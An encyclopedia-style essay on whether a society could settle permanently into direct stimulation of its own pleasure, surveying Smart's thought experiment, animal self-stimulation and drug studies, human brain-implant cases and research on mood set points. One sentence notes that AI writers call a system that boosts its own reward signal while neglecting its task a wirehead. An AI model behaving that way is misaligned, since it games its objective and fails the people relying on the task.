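# Civilizational wireheading: could a society settle permanently into stimulating its own pleasure?

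## What is civilizational wireheading?

Civilizational wireheading is a possible future in which a society produces its pleasure by acting directly on the brain and gives up its other pursuits as a result. "Wireheading" alone refers to the individual version, in which a person or animal gets reward or pleasure by acting on the brain's reward system, without the activities that normally cause it. The reward system is the set of brain circuits that make an animal seek, repeat and enjoy things. Philosophers have used the idea mainly to test theories of what makes a life good, while a smaller group of writers on the long-run future has treated it as something that might happen.

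*Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973) contains an early description of a whole society living this way. In his half of the book, J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, and asks whether pleasure is the only thing that makes consequences good. He had read about laboratory rats that would work a lever to send current into their own brains, and he imagined a human equivalent, the "electrode operator", with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He then imagined a society with automatic factories, security from disease and a few hours' work a week, in which people spend their free time at the switch. His first reaction was that ethics could not be aiming at this. He wanted to say that people were made for higher things, though he knew that evolution had not made them for anything.

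Critics of strong sensual pleasures usually object that they spoil later ones. Heavy drinking leads to a hangover and worse, while a taste for poetry or mathematics keeps giving pleasure and often benefits other people too. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, called pleasures that lead to further pleasures "fecund". Smart saw that the objection might not apply to electrodes, since the current would bypass much of the body's chemistry and might leave no hangover. He therefore described two ways the society could turn out.

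In one of Smart's two scenarios, the operator enjoys the electrodes so much that he neglects everything else, everyone becomes an operator, and the human race dies out. In the other, a man does his full share of work at the office or factory and comes home to a few hours of contented stimulation with no bad after-effects. Medicine, engineering, agriculture and architecture then improve until most people can spend most of their time this way without causing hunger, disease or squalor. Smart thought that a pure hedonist, someone who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, would have to call this second society the goal humanity had been striving for. He did not go that far himself. He was sure that the operators would be contented and enjoying themselves, but he hesitated to call them happy, because calling someone happy partly expresses approval of their way of living.

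The two societies differ factually, in how far stimulation crowds out other motives and how much work the society still needs from its members. Smart supposed different facts for each, without offering evidence on either point.

### Where the word comes from

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain regions of the brain would press a lever to stimulate themselves. Some pressed every few seconds for hours and ignored food. Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, traces the term to Larry Niven's Known Space science fiction stories, in which addicts run a current into the pleasure centre of the brain and commonly die of self-neglect. It is less certain who first used the word. *Origin of "Wirehead"?* is a message board thread, and so weak evidence, but one reader there went back to Niven's 1969 novella and found only "current addiction", then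 found "wirehead" in a 1973 story. Another credits William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959). Writers on artificial intelligence later applied the word to a system that increases its own reward signal and neglects the task the signal was supposed to measure.

### Three conditions and some test cases

The civilizational case has three conditions: a society's members get their reward by direct stimulation, all or nearly all of them stop pursuing other things for their own sake, and this state persists through later generations or very long lives.

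Dropping any one of these conditions would make the definition cover something quite different. Without direct stimulation, any society fond of entertainment could count. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) include gambling, computer games and social networks alongside drugs and electrodes, arguing that a well-designed score can produce intense pleasure with no physical intervention in the brain. That breadth is reasonable for a study of addiction, but it obscures what would happen if pleasure no longer depended on activity at all. Without the lapse of other goals, a population that took a harmless euphoriant at weekends would qualify. Without persistence, so would a bad drug epidemic. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that past addictions either spread slowly enough for societies to develop countermeasures or stayed within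 a small part of the population.

Four imagined societies test the definition further. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), citizens take a euphoric drug called soma. In the second society, people live inside a simulated world of satisfying events. In the third, people are born happier than anyone is now but stay active. In the fourth, people have edited their desires so that the world already satisfies them. The table compares these societies with Smart's two outcomes.

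| Society | Direct stimulation | Other goals lapse | State persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart's operators, neglecting everything | Yes | Yes | No, they die out |
| Smart's operators, with perfected industry | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by assumption |
| Huxley's soma | In part | In part | Yes |
| Simulated world | No | Outside the simulation | Possibly |
| Born happier, still active | Yes | No | Yes |
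| Edited desires | No | Depends on the edit | Probably |

Smart's second society is a less clear example than it seems. An operator who works only to keep the current flowing has no other ends left, but if he also plays cricket because he likes it, stimulation is a strong hobby. Smart's text initially allows either reading. The society comes near the definition only when most people spend most of their time at the switch.

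People usually first compare civilizational wireheading to soma, the drug in Huxley's *Brave New World*. BLTC Research (1999), a site that argues for engineered well-being, lists soma among the stereotypes that distort the subject and describes it as "chemical euphoria underwriting a society of cognitive stagnation". Soma does act on the brain, but the novel's rulers control citizens mainly through conditioning, which shapes what they want from before birth. Citizens still hold jobs, play games and pursue lovers, though the rulers have deliberately suppressed serious art, science and religion. The society's stability comes from this management rather than from the drug.

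A simulated world separates pleasure from reality but keeps it tied to activity. The standard example for one individual is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives a person any experiences he likes. *Why a commitment to pluralism should limit how humanity is reengineered* extends the idea to a whole society, including the generations born into it. A person in such a machine may believe that he is writing a novel, struggle with the plot and feel proud of the last page. His reward system works normally but responds to false information. His goals in the outside world have lapsed, but he still has many goals inside the machine. Some designs could also stimulate the brain directly, such as the virtual-reality games that Turchin and Denkenberger mention. Those would meet the condition of direct stimulation, and whether the player's other goals lapsed would then depend on how much the game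 still mattered to him.

Advocates of a society born happier especially want to distinguish it from wireheading. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*, a page by the philosopher David Pearce, contrasts wireheading with what he calls paradise engineering, the use of genetic engineering and nanotechnology to replace suffering with lifelong "gradients" of well-being, so that experience is always pleasant but still varies. Changing the genes that set people's hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant experience feels) would act directly on the source of reward, and an inherited change would last. But the society would not meet the remaining condition for civilizational wireheading, because its people are meant to keep wanting and doing things. If they stopped, it would meet that condition too, so the distinction depends largely on whether variation within pleasure can guide action.

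*The Pleasure Principle as a Tool for Scientific Forecasting of Human Self-Evolution* (Argonov, 2014) describes a society closer to the borderline. Its "intensive" scenario supposes that pleasure has a natural ceiling and that people have reached it. They feel maximal happiness almost all the time, need no particular entertainment, and most likely program themselves to work in medicine, security and energy production. All of their work goes into keeping themselves alive and pleased, so they are wireheads if upkeep does not count as another goal.

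Edited desires raise a different difficulty. *Artificial Programming of Human Needs* (Argonov, 2008) distinguishes stimulating pleasure, which adds a new pleasant thing to seek, from reprogramming needs, which changes how much comfort existing things bring, so that a person might come to enjoy healthy food, hard physical labour or even pain. After reprogramming, people still get their reward through activities and events, so the condition of direct stimulation is not met. Whether they abandon other goals depends on what the editor chose. A society edited to love research might do more research than any before it, but one edited to want only what it already had would have no reason to do anything beyond preserving it.

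That last society might not even be pleasant. Smart distinguished contentment, which is roughly the absence of unsatisfied desires, from pleasure, which also requires that some desires are being satisfied. A stone has no unsatisfied desires, and complete unconsciousness would be the limiting case of contentment. An editor who removed people's desires one by one could therefore leave a population perfectly contented but without any pleasure. A hedonist would consider that state worthless, and someone using an electrode to stimulate their own pleasure would not recognise it as their own condition.

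### How long is permanent?

Two terms define persistence more precisely. Lock-in means that some feature of a civilization stays fixed for a very long time and is hard or impossible to reverse. An absorbing state, a term from the theory of random processes, is a state that a system can enter but never leave, such as extinction for a species.

Suppose that a wireheaded society has the same probability *p*, in every century, of returning to ordinary life. It then lasts at least *n* centuries with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and its average duration is 1/*p* centuries. If *p* is one in a hundred, the average is 10,000 years, and the society has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. Most people would call that lock-in, which is enough for the definition. The state is absorbing only if *p* = 0, because a society with any constant chance above zero of leaving will leave eventually, if nothing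 destroys it first.

The stricter notion matters because small risks accumulate. If a civilization runs a small, constant risk each century of entering a state it can never leave, then over a long enough future it will almost certainly end up in that state or another like it. This conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. People may learn to resist, or may build institutions that lower the risk each century, and then the total risk can stay small forever. Smart's dying operators show another possibility, in which wireheading is a passing phase and the absorbing state is the extinction that follows.

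Turchin and Denkenberger's paper, a rare study of the civilizational risk, concerns that second route, through wireheading to collapse. They argue that technology is making stimulation stronger, cheaper and easier to get, and that some methods could spread as pure knowledge, which police cannot seize at a border. One of their examples is yeast that researchers altered in 2015 to produce an opioid. The dangerous case, in their view, is a method that is simple to use, tempts users to raise the dose, gives them a motive to recruit others, and does its harm slowly enough to become common before anyone is alarmed. They conclude that wireheading alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, because they find it hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time and expect natural selection to favour people who are reluctant to start. But they think lower fertility, overdoses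 and self-neglect could help to bring about a collapse, which could later end in extinction. The paper lists mechanisms without giving their probabilities, and it is plainly a draft. One sentence that should define a key term ends in dots, and Turchin asked for feedback to improve the analysis when he posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum. The paper also concerns an epidemic more than a settled way of life, so little of it applies to a society that had made stimulation safe.

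### Lasting, upkeep and value

Arguments about wireheaded societies often conflate three questions: whether the wireheading would last, who would maintain it, and whether it would be good.

Whether civilizational wireheading would last depends on motivation, reproduction and selection. Critics who cite the lever-pressing rat to prove that wireheading is bad show at most that it is bad for a rat that nobody feeds. Argonov thinks that people who enjoyed every moment would want to keep living, and so would look after themselves. He may be wrong, but this is a prediction about behaviour, and someone could accept it and still find the life he describes repellent.

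A wireheaded society would need someone or something to maintain it. Smart stipulated automatic factories, but did not ask who would repair them or who could turn them off. A society whose members had lost interest in everything but stimulation might survive for a very long time if other people, machines or an AI system reliably supplied, repaired and protected it. How long it lasted would then depend almost entirely on this caretaker, rather than on the psychology of the people stimulating themselves.

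How long a wireheaded society lasts does not settle whether its way of life is good. A million years of it could be a great deal of good or, if the life is empty, a very large waste. Smart saw that two utilitarians who agreed about everything else might still recommend very different courses of action because they disagreed about what happiness consists of. He took this to be a difference of ultimate attitude.

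## What does direct stimulation of reward do to animals and people?

Smart based his imagined electrode operators on what he had read about rats, and most later writers on wireheading have also started from rats. The experiments support narrower conclusions than later accounts of them suggest. A small number of people have also controlled electrical stimulation of their own brains, and many of them described something other than bliss.

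### Rats at the lever

Olds found the effect while trying to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, as he recalled in a passage that HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces. Researchers at Yale had just found places in the brain where electric current made an animal avoid whatever had triggered the current, and Olds wanted to see whether current elsewhere might attract an animal. His first rat wandered around an enclosure about five feet square, attached to light wires from above, and received a quarter-second of 60-hertz current each time he pressed a button. According to a memoir of Olds from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), the rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last shock.

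In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) tested 15 rats in a Skinner box, a small chamber with a lever that records each press. A press sent a brief burst of current through electrodes fixed in the rat's brain. They compared each rat's pressing with the current on and off to avoid mistaking general restlessness for reward. The largest effects came from the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain. Four rats with electrodes there pressed at least once every half minute for 75 to 92 per cent of the time that current was available. One rat pressed just over 7,500 times in 12 hours of testing and averaged 742 presses an hour while the lever worked, or about one every five seconds. When the experimenters cut the current, pressing soon stopped.

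Rats also kept pressing the lever for current in the cingulate cortex and in a tract that runs to the thalamus. At other sites, the current had no effect or drove them away. Olds later sampled 76 points across the midbrain and forebrain roughly at random, and found that rats sought the current at 36 of them and avoided it at 11. Location matters in people too. When doctors treated a 65-year-old woman for Parkinson's disease, current two millimetres below the site that relieved her symptoms caused severe depression, which lifted after they switched it off.

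The experimenters killed the rats in Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment to section their brains and find where each electrode lay. Many people have heard that the rats pressed until they starved, but they had no food lever to neglect. A French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon describes a rat that stimulates itself without stopping and no longer takes the time to eat. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, describes rats pressing thousands of times an hour with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger. Both descriptions fit later experiments better than the 1954 one.

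In a later experiment, described in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let hungry rats press a lever for food only during a short daily session, then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation. Rats with septal electrodes still earned enough food, but those with hypothalamic electrodes spent most of the session pressing for stimulation and ate too little to survive.

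The short session matters because time spent at one lever was lost to the other. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer removed that constraint by giving rats stimulation, food and water around the clock. One rat averaged about 29 presses a minute for 20 days, or some 840,000 presses, and the animals still ate and slept enough to stay in good condition. Under these conditions, rats neglect themselves much less than is usually claimed. They fit meals and sleep around the lever, somewhat as the man in Smart's better-run society fits his stimulation around his office work.

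Valenstein and Beer's result shows that rats can receive strong electrical reward and still look after themselves adequately when doing so takes little effort. It does not show that the lever is harmless, because a rat in a laboratory cage has food within reach and nothing to raise, defend or repair.

### Monkeys with a supply of drugs

Drugs also act directly on the reward system, and experimenters have given animals free access to them for long periods. Usually a monkey wears a harness with a fine tube running into a vein and presses a lever to pump in a dose. Rhesus monkeys that could take cocaine for four hours a day kept their intake steady for months. When the experimenters raised the dose per press, the monkeys pressed less often and took almost the same total.

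This regulation broke down when access never stopped. In 1976 Chris Johanson, Robert Balster and a colleague gave untrained monkeys continuous access to one of several stimulants. Two monkeys received 0.2 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram of body weight with every press, and both died within five days. Rats show a milder version of the same pattern. George Koob explains in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* that researchers long limited rats to three hours of cocaine a day or less because this produced very stable intake, and that they later used longer daily access to model escalating use.

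Monkeys with unlimited opioids generally survived far longer. Gerald Deneau, Tomoji Yanagita and Maurice Seevers reported in 1969 that monkeys on morphine raised their intake over several weeks, then levelled off and stayed in fair health while the supply held. Opioids can still kill by overdose. In *Self-administration of heroin, acetylmethadol, morphine, and methadone in rhesus monkeys* (1978), Harrigan and Downs reported that high doses of methadone and a related drug caused stupor or respiratory failure in some animals, which the antidote naloxone partly or completely reversed. The most direct comparison is a 1985 experiment in which Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise gave rats unlimited access to either cocaine or heroin for 30 days. In the cocaine group 90 per cent died, against 36 per cent of the heroin group, and the heroin rats kept up their grooming and body weight much better.

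Stimulants suppress appetite and sleep and can cause convulsions, which accounts for much of the difference in survival times. Survival times therefore reflect each drug's side effects more than the strength of its reward, and those side effects would matter to a caretaker choosing a method for a whole society. Electrodes avoid this particular danger because they add no drug to the bloodstream.

Animals generally still care about other rewards even when they can get cocaine. Peele and DeGrandpre reviewed the animal and human research and concluded that animals balance the rewards available to them, with cocaine a strong but far from overwhelming one. A 2007 experiment by Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues supports this conclusion: when rats had to choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, 94 per cent preferred the water. Most of the alarming results come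 from experiments in which caged animals had one source of reward and very little else to do.

Lever-pressing is also an imperfect guide to what people enjoy. Johanson and Balster (1978) collected results from 17 laboratories or groups that had tested more than 90 compounds by the same basic method. Each laboratory trained monkeys to press for a drug such as cocaine, swapped in the test drug, and checked whether more than half the animals took more of it than of salt water. Monkeys pressed for most of the stimulants, opioids and barbiturates that people abuse. They did not press for LSD, mescaline or the active ingredient of cannabis, which many people take for enjoyment. They did press for procaine, a dentist's anaesthetic. Heroin and codeine gave similar results, although heroin causes far more trouble, so Johanson and Balster warned that the method can show whether a drug reinforces pressing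 but cannot rank drugs.

### People with a switch

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in 1950. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* described two people who could stimulate several sites in their own brains. For 17 weeks, one of them, a man with narcolepsy (a disorder that causes sudden sleep), wore a stimulator that counted his presses. The neurophysiologist José Delgado retold the case in *Physical Control of the Mind*. The man pressed most often to stimulate a point in the septal region, which made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, and said he sometimes pressed frantically because he was trying to.

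Heath's other patient had epilepsy, and the button he pressed most sent current to part of the thalamus. The current made him irritable. He told Heath that it brought him close to recovering a memory he could not quite grasp, and that he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus. The number of presses alone would have wrongly suggested that stimulating this site gave him the most pleasure.

Heath's best-known subject is patient B-19, whom Moan and Heath (1972) describe in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* as a 24-year-old with temporal lobe epilepsy and repeated hospital admissions for chronic suicidal depression. When he had control of the button, he pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session. Moan and Heath report that he felt pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, and that he protested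 vigorously when staff disconnected him. The sessions were too short for him to neglect much, so his case shows how strongly the stimulation attracted him but little about its consequences.

The treatment was meant to make him heterosexual. Heath and Moan paired the stimulation with sexual material involving women, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. Homosexuality is not an illness, and the patient was suicidal and depended on them for care, so he was in a poor position to refuse. They had one subject, no comparison condition and a stake in finding success. Alan Baumeister, who examined the Tulane programme in 2000, concluded that it had neither a scientific nor a clinical justification. ZME Science (2013) called most of Heath's experiments very successful, but that judgement rests largely on Heath's own reports. He filmed many of the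 sessions, but outsiders have had trouble checking the films. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes its writer's 2005 request to see them, which Tulane did not grant.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) gives a more careful account of compulsive use. The patient, a 48-year-old woman, had an electrode in her right thalamus to control chronic pain. She found that the current also produced erotic sensations, and she began turning it up. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that worked the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She had attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she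 soon demanded the device back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

Tests during stimulation found increased activity on both sides of her brain, although the electrode was on only one. Portenoy and his colleagues took the case as proof that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, which is treatment through implanted electrodes. One patient is enough to establish that, but not to show how common it is. It is probably rare, since tens of thousands of people have since received such implants for movement disorders and there are few comparable reports. However, most of them have electrodes at sites that doctors chose for other reasons, and their doctors limit how far they can change the settings.

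Psychiatrists have also deliberately stimulated the reward system to treat severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 2008, Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues in Germany reported stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the forebrain that is central to reward, in three depressed patients. Soon after the current was switched on, one man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited the cathedral, and he went to see it the next day. Another patient wanted to take up bowling again. Neither had asked for more current. In people who had lost interest in almost everything, stimulation made ordinary activities attractive again, which is close to the opposite of wireheading.

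*How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a harder case. A 33-year-old man had an electrode in the nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While his doctor adjusted the device, he rated his happiness at each voltage. His rating rose to the top of the scale, where he found the feeling almost too much. They settled on a lower setting that relieved his symptoms. The next day he felt fine, but he asked whether the doctor could turn the device up a little so he could be happier for the next few weeks. The doctor refused. The paper weighs the man's wishes against the risk that euphoria would cloud his judgement and against the purpose of the treatment.

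That patient calmly asked for a better mood and accepted the refusal. He was not desperate, and he was not neglecting anything. A request like his seems to tell us more about how a society might take up stimulation than the frantic rat's behavior does, because a less scrupulous doctor could have agreed to it.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent several decades showing that the drive to get a reward and the pleasure of having it depend on partly separate brain processes, which he calls "wanting" and "liking". Early researchers assumed that an animal works hardest for what it enjoys most. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits Olds and Milner with introducing pleasure to the study of the brain, at a time when theories of learning centered on reward, or reinforcement. Reinforcement, though, means only that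 an action becomes more frequent when a certain event follows it, whether or not the animal enjoys that event.

His method needs a measure of liking that does not depend on effort. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips and stick out their tongues when something sweet touches the mouth, and they gape at bitter tastes. Experimenters can squirt a solution into a rat's mouth and count these reactions on video. Because the rat does not have to do anything to get the taste, the count measures pleasure separately from motivation.

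Berridge and Terry Robinson then destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward systems of some rats. Dopamine is the chemical messenger that most people associate with pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have died without tube feeding, yet they still reacted to sugar in their mouths with the usual signs of liking. In a later experiment, mice with a genetic change that left extra dopamine between their brain cells went after sweet rewards more eagerly than normal mice, but showed no more signs of enjoying them. So wanting fell or rose with dopamine, while liking stayed about the same.

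Electrical stimulation can also make rats want food without making them enjoy it more. Current in the hypothalamus can make a rat that has just eaten start eating again, and rats will press a lever for current at many of the same sites. This puzzled researchers in the 1960s, because if the current simply produced hunger, the rats would be working to make themselves hungry. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein tested whether the current made food taste better. The rats ate far more while it was on, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking and, if anything, slightly more aversion.

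Liking has its own, smaller sites in the brain. When Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid-like drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in rats' nucleus accumbens, the rats showed at least twice as many signs of enjoying sugar. Injecting the same drug into the surrounding tissue made rats eat more without increasing their enjoyment.

Wanting without liking is a good explanation for compulsive pressing. Each burst of current may briefly raise the urge for another, so the animal presses again whether or not it feels any pleasure. This would fit how quickly Olds and Milner's rats stopped pressing once the current was turned off, since an urge created by the current should fade without it. It would also fit Heath's narcoleptic patient, who felt he was building up to an orgasm but never reached it. Berridge has suggested the same explanation for B-19, whose electrode may have increased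 his desire for sex and for the button more than it increased his pleasure.

B-19 fits that account less well, because Moan and Heath write that he reported pleasure and euphoria. Their hopes may have coloured their report, but surgeons placing electrodes near the nucleus accumbens in other patients have also seen sudden smiles, laughter and elation. Electrical stimulation evidently can produce real pleasure at some sites. Berridge's experiments don't rule this out; they show only that we can't identify those sites by counting presses. A civilization that tuned its stimulators by how eagerly people used them might end up with a population that craved stimulation intensely but enjoyed it very little.

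### Does the effect wear off?

Many pleasures weaken with repetition, an effect called tolerance. A drug user, for example, may come to need larger doses for the same high. Pearce and other advocates of engineered happiness have argued that electrical stimulation remains as rewarding after days as after minutes. If so, one of the strongest practical objections to a life of stimulation would no longer hold.

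The best evidence against tolerance comes from studies of thresholds in rats. An experimenter varies the strength or frequency of the current and finds the lowest level at which the rat will still work for it. If tolerance were developing, that level should rise over time, because the rat would need more current to get the same effect. Instead, it stays so steady for weeks or months that pharmacologists use it as a baseline for measuring, for example, how a new drug affects reward. Valenstein and Beer's rat, which was still pressing after 20 days, is also consistent with a lack of tolerance, as is the observation in *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979) that animals, including people, sometimes stimulate themselves to the point of exhaustion.

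Thresholds measure willingness to work, however, so they track wanting at least as much as liking. A rat whose enjoyment had faded while its urge stayed strong would show the same steady threshold. Most threshold studies also run for only about an hour a day, which gives the brain a long time to recover. With less time to recover, the brain does adapt. Rats that escalate their cocaine intake under long daily access show rising thresholds for electrical reward, and so do rats in withdrawal from stimulants. Koob uses these findings to argue that addiction leaves the reward system underactive. Drugs affect that system far more broadly than an electrode does, so the findings may not apply to electrical stimulation, but they do show that the circuits which make stimulation rewarding can lose sensitivity.

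There is little evidence on whether people develop tolerance to the stimulation. Portenoy and colleagues' patient kept trying to increase her current for years, which looks like tolerance, but she may equally have wanted a stronger sensation than her device had ever given her. Heath's patients used their buttons for hours or weeks, and he did not publish repeated ratings that would settle the question.

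The longest records of stimulation come from patients treated for depression. Andrea Crowell, Helen Mayberg and colleagues followed 28 people with electrodes below the front of the corpus callosum for up to eight years, and at least half had responded at each yearly check from the second year on. Symptoms tend to return when a battery runs down or a doctor turns the device off, so the stimulation was evidently still having an effect. But these patients were getting relief from depression, at settings doctors had chosen to avoid euphoria. When doctors raise the voltage near the nucleus accumbens, the resulting elation often fades within hours or days, even though the improvement in depression lasts. This fading is consistent with tolerance to euphoria, but it has received little systematic study because doctors regard euphoria as a side effect and adjust the device to get rid of it.

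Controlled trials also leave it unclear how much of the improvement comes from the current. In a trial that Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published in 2017, 90 depressed patients had electrodes at the site that Crowell and Mayberg used. Over six months, 20 per cent of those receiving stimulation responded, compared with 17 per cent of those whose device was off. Results improved over the following two years, when everyone received stimulation, but there was no longer a comparison group.

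Newer methods mostly aim to restore a normal mood with less current. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues in San Francisco reported on a woman with severe depression whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity that went with her worst symptoms. Each time it did, it delivered six seconds of current elsewhere in the reward system, up to 300 times a day, or half an hour in total. A device that adjusts itself to what it measures in this way is called closed-loop. In 2025 Valerie Voon and colleagues reported on 26 patients in China with electrodes in and beside the nucleus accumbens. Half of them improved substantially and nine no longer met the criteria for depression, though everyone knew that the current was on. The same year Thomas Riis, Jan Kubanek and colleagues at the University of Utah published a trial of focused ultrasound, which reaches deep parts of the brain through the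 intact skull. In 22 people with depression, sadness fell more after real treatment than after sham treatment.

The ultrasound result matters most for the wider question because surgery has been the main barrier to electrical stimulation, and a method that works through the skull would remove that barrier. But Riis and Kubanek's group measured depression over days, and the treatment worked by calming an overactive region. Their trial was not designed to test whether ultrasound could keep a healthy person in a state of pleasure.

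### From weeks to a lifetime

A laboratory rat lives for two or three years, so 20 days of continuous access covers about 2 per cent of its life, equivalent to a little over a year and a half of an 80-year human life. Brains change gradually in response to drugs, stress, training and age, so the rat's result may not hold over a whole lifetime.

The rats also controlled the lever, and this may matter more than the duration. They took current in short bursts with gaps between them. Warren Roberts found in the 1950s that at some sites in the hypothalamus, animals seek the current when it starts but try to get away from it when it continues. He tested 14 rats with half-second bursts at such sites, and nine pressed more than usual, although longer stimulation in the same region made animals try to escape. Peak stimulation, which would hold pleasure at its maximum all the time, would need current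 that stays pleasant without interruption. Eager pressing for short bursts is poor evidence that any site can provide this, and the rats may partly want the change itself.

These human cases involve ill people whose doctors had placed the electrodes for other purposes. The woman with the thalamic electrode had the longest period of heavy use, and she grew anxious and inactive. The man who wanted to be a little happier had a steady, moderate mood that seemed to suit him, but he had only had that setting for a day when he made his request. No group has reported the case that would matter most for a wireheaded society, a healthy person with an electrode in one of Berridge's liking sites who chooses the setting and keeps it for decades. The electrode studies also leave open whether that person's enjoyment would hold steady or drift back towards an inherited hedonic set point, the level of mood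 to which people tend to return.

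## Could pleasure be made permanent without disabling people?

Lifelong pleasure may be hard to sustain because mood may drift back to where it started. If it does not, people may lose the feelings that guide their actions. Advocates of engineered happiness think good design can solve both problems by raising the level to which mood returns and letting it vary above that level.

### What pulls mood back

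The evidence for a personal baseline comes mostly from surveying the same people for years. Skaug, Waaktaar and Torgersen (2026), in *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, studied 2,879 Norwegian twins in three rounds about two years apart. In each round, the twins rated their lives on a ten-step ladder from the worst possible life to the best, and ticked off which of 38 events had happened to them in the past year. Between 36 and 40 per cent of the differences between people stayed the same throughout, but more than half shifted from one round to the next, so people's wellbeing seems to be tied fairly loosely to a baseline. Having more bad events than usual explained at most 1 per cent of the later change in a person's rating. However, the questionnaire counted events without weighing them, so a parent's death added no more than a milder misfortune.

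Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, whose essay *Wireheading Done Right* (2016) proposes a design for permanent pleasure, describes a model in which mood varies randomly but is pulled back toward a set point, μ. Without the random variation, mood *x* changes at the rate θ(μ − *x*), where θ is the strength of the pull. After a single good event, *x* gradually returns to μ.

If a device permanently adds a constant *u* to the rate of change, mood settles where θ(μ − *x*) + *u* = 0, which gives *x* = μ + *u*/θ. With a set point of 5, a pull of 0.5 a day and a push of 1 a day, mood rises to 7 and stays there. So the pull that explains recovery from ordinary events would not erase the gain from a device that never switched off. For the gain to disappear, the brain must also adapt to the device, so that the push weakens or the set point falls.

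In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) lists several ways the brain might adapt to persistent stimulation. Nerve cells carry fewer receptors, the brain changes how much of a chemical messenger it makes and reabsorbs, and inhibitory cells hold back the dopamine neurons. Over longer periods, reward circuits change which genes they use. This is an advocate's summary, but it fits the finding that reward thresholds rise in rats with long daily access to cocaine. Gómez-Emilsson adds that the brain often overshoots, so too much of a calming drug leads to a long spell of low-level anxiety, and too much of a stimulant to one of low mood.

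Pearce wrote in his original 1999 essay, HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, that electrical stimulation "never palls" and that boredom becomes impossible if the right cells fire. He also described a web of feedback that stops ordinary well-being from lasting, so he must have thought that electrical stimulation was not subject to it. By 2026 he was emphasizing this feedback and arguing that a durable change has to reach the genes that set it. The later position is safer, since the steady thresholds of self-stimulating rats may reflect wanting more than liking.

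### How much of well-being is inherited?

Twin studies estimate this from a simple comparison. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely, genes are the likely reason, and twice the difference between the two correlations gives the heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences:

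*h*² = 2(*r* identical − *r* fraternal)

*Worldwide Well-Being* (Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues, 2023) started from life-satisfaction correlations of 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins, taken from studies within single countries, which give a heritability of 38 per cent. It then simulated twins in 157 countries, using each country's actual average and spread, and the worldwide figure fell to 31 or 32 per cent. The figure fell because twins share a country whatever their genes, and national averages ranged from about 2.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland on a ladder from 0 to 10. The simulation assumed that heritability averages the same everywhere, which nobody has checked in most of those countries. Even so, such large gaps between countries make it hard to believe that genes alone fix how well people think their lives are going.

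Pearce puts the genetic share of long-term well-being at 40 to 60 per cent. That is high compared with estimates based on a single questionnaire. *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) found estimates from 0 to 64 per cent across 30 studies, and averages usually fall between 32 and 40 per cent. But genes account for more of the differences that persist over time. They accounted for 81 per cent of the stable differences among the Norwegian twins, and *Swedish Well-Being* (2026) gives 60 to 70 per cent for the stable lifetime component. Pearce's range is therefore reasonable for long-term well-being, which is what he wants to change.

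Heritability describes differences within one population under its present conditions, not how far engineers could change a person's happiness. Røysamb had already stressed in *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* (2018) that it varies with culture and age. The ladder also measures how people judge their lives, which is not the same as hedonic tone. Geneticists do not know what to edit, since the variants they have identified explain only 1 to 2 per cent of the variance. Twin studies cover only the existing range of happiness, so they provide no evidence about a population whose average person was happier than anyone alive today.

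### Why pleasure has to vary

The usual objection to peak stimulation is that people can't use a pleasure signal stuck at its maximum to tell whether one option is better than another.

Suppose someone can stay in bed, cook a meal or repair the failing power supply that runs their house. Under peak stimulation, all three feel like a 10 out of 10, so pleasure gives them no reason to choose the repair. If the options instead felt like 7, 8 and 9, the person would repair the power supply, and even staying in bed would be very pleasant. Pearce's gradients of well-being are meant to guide action in this way.

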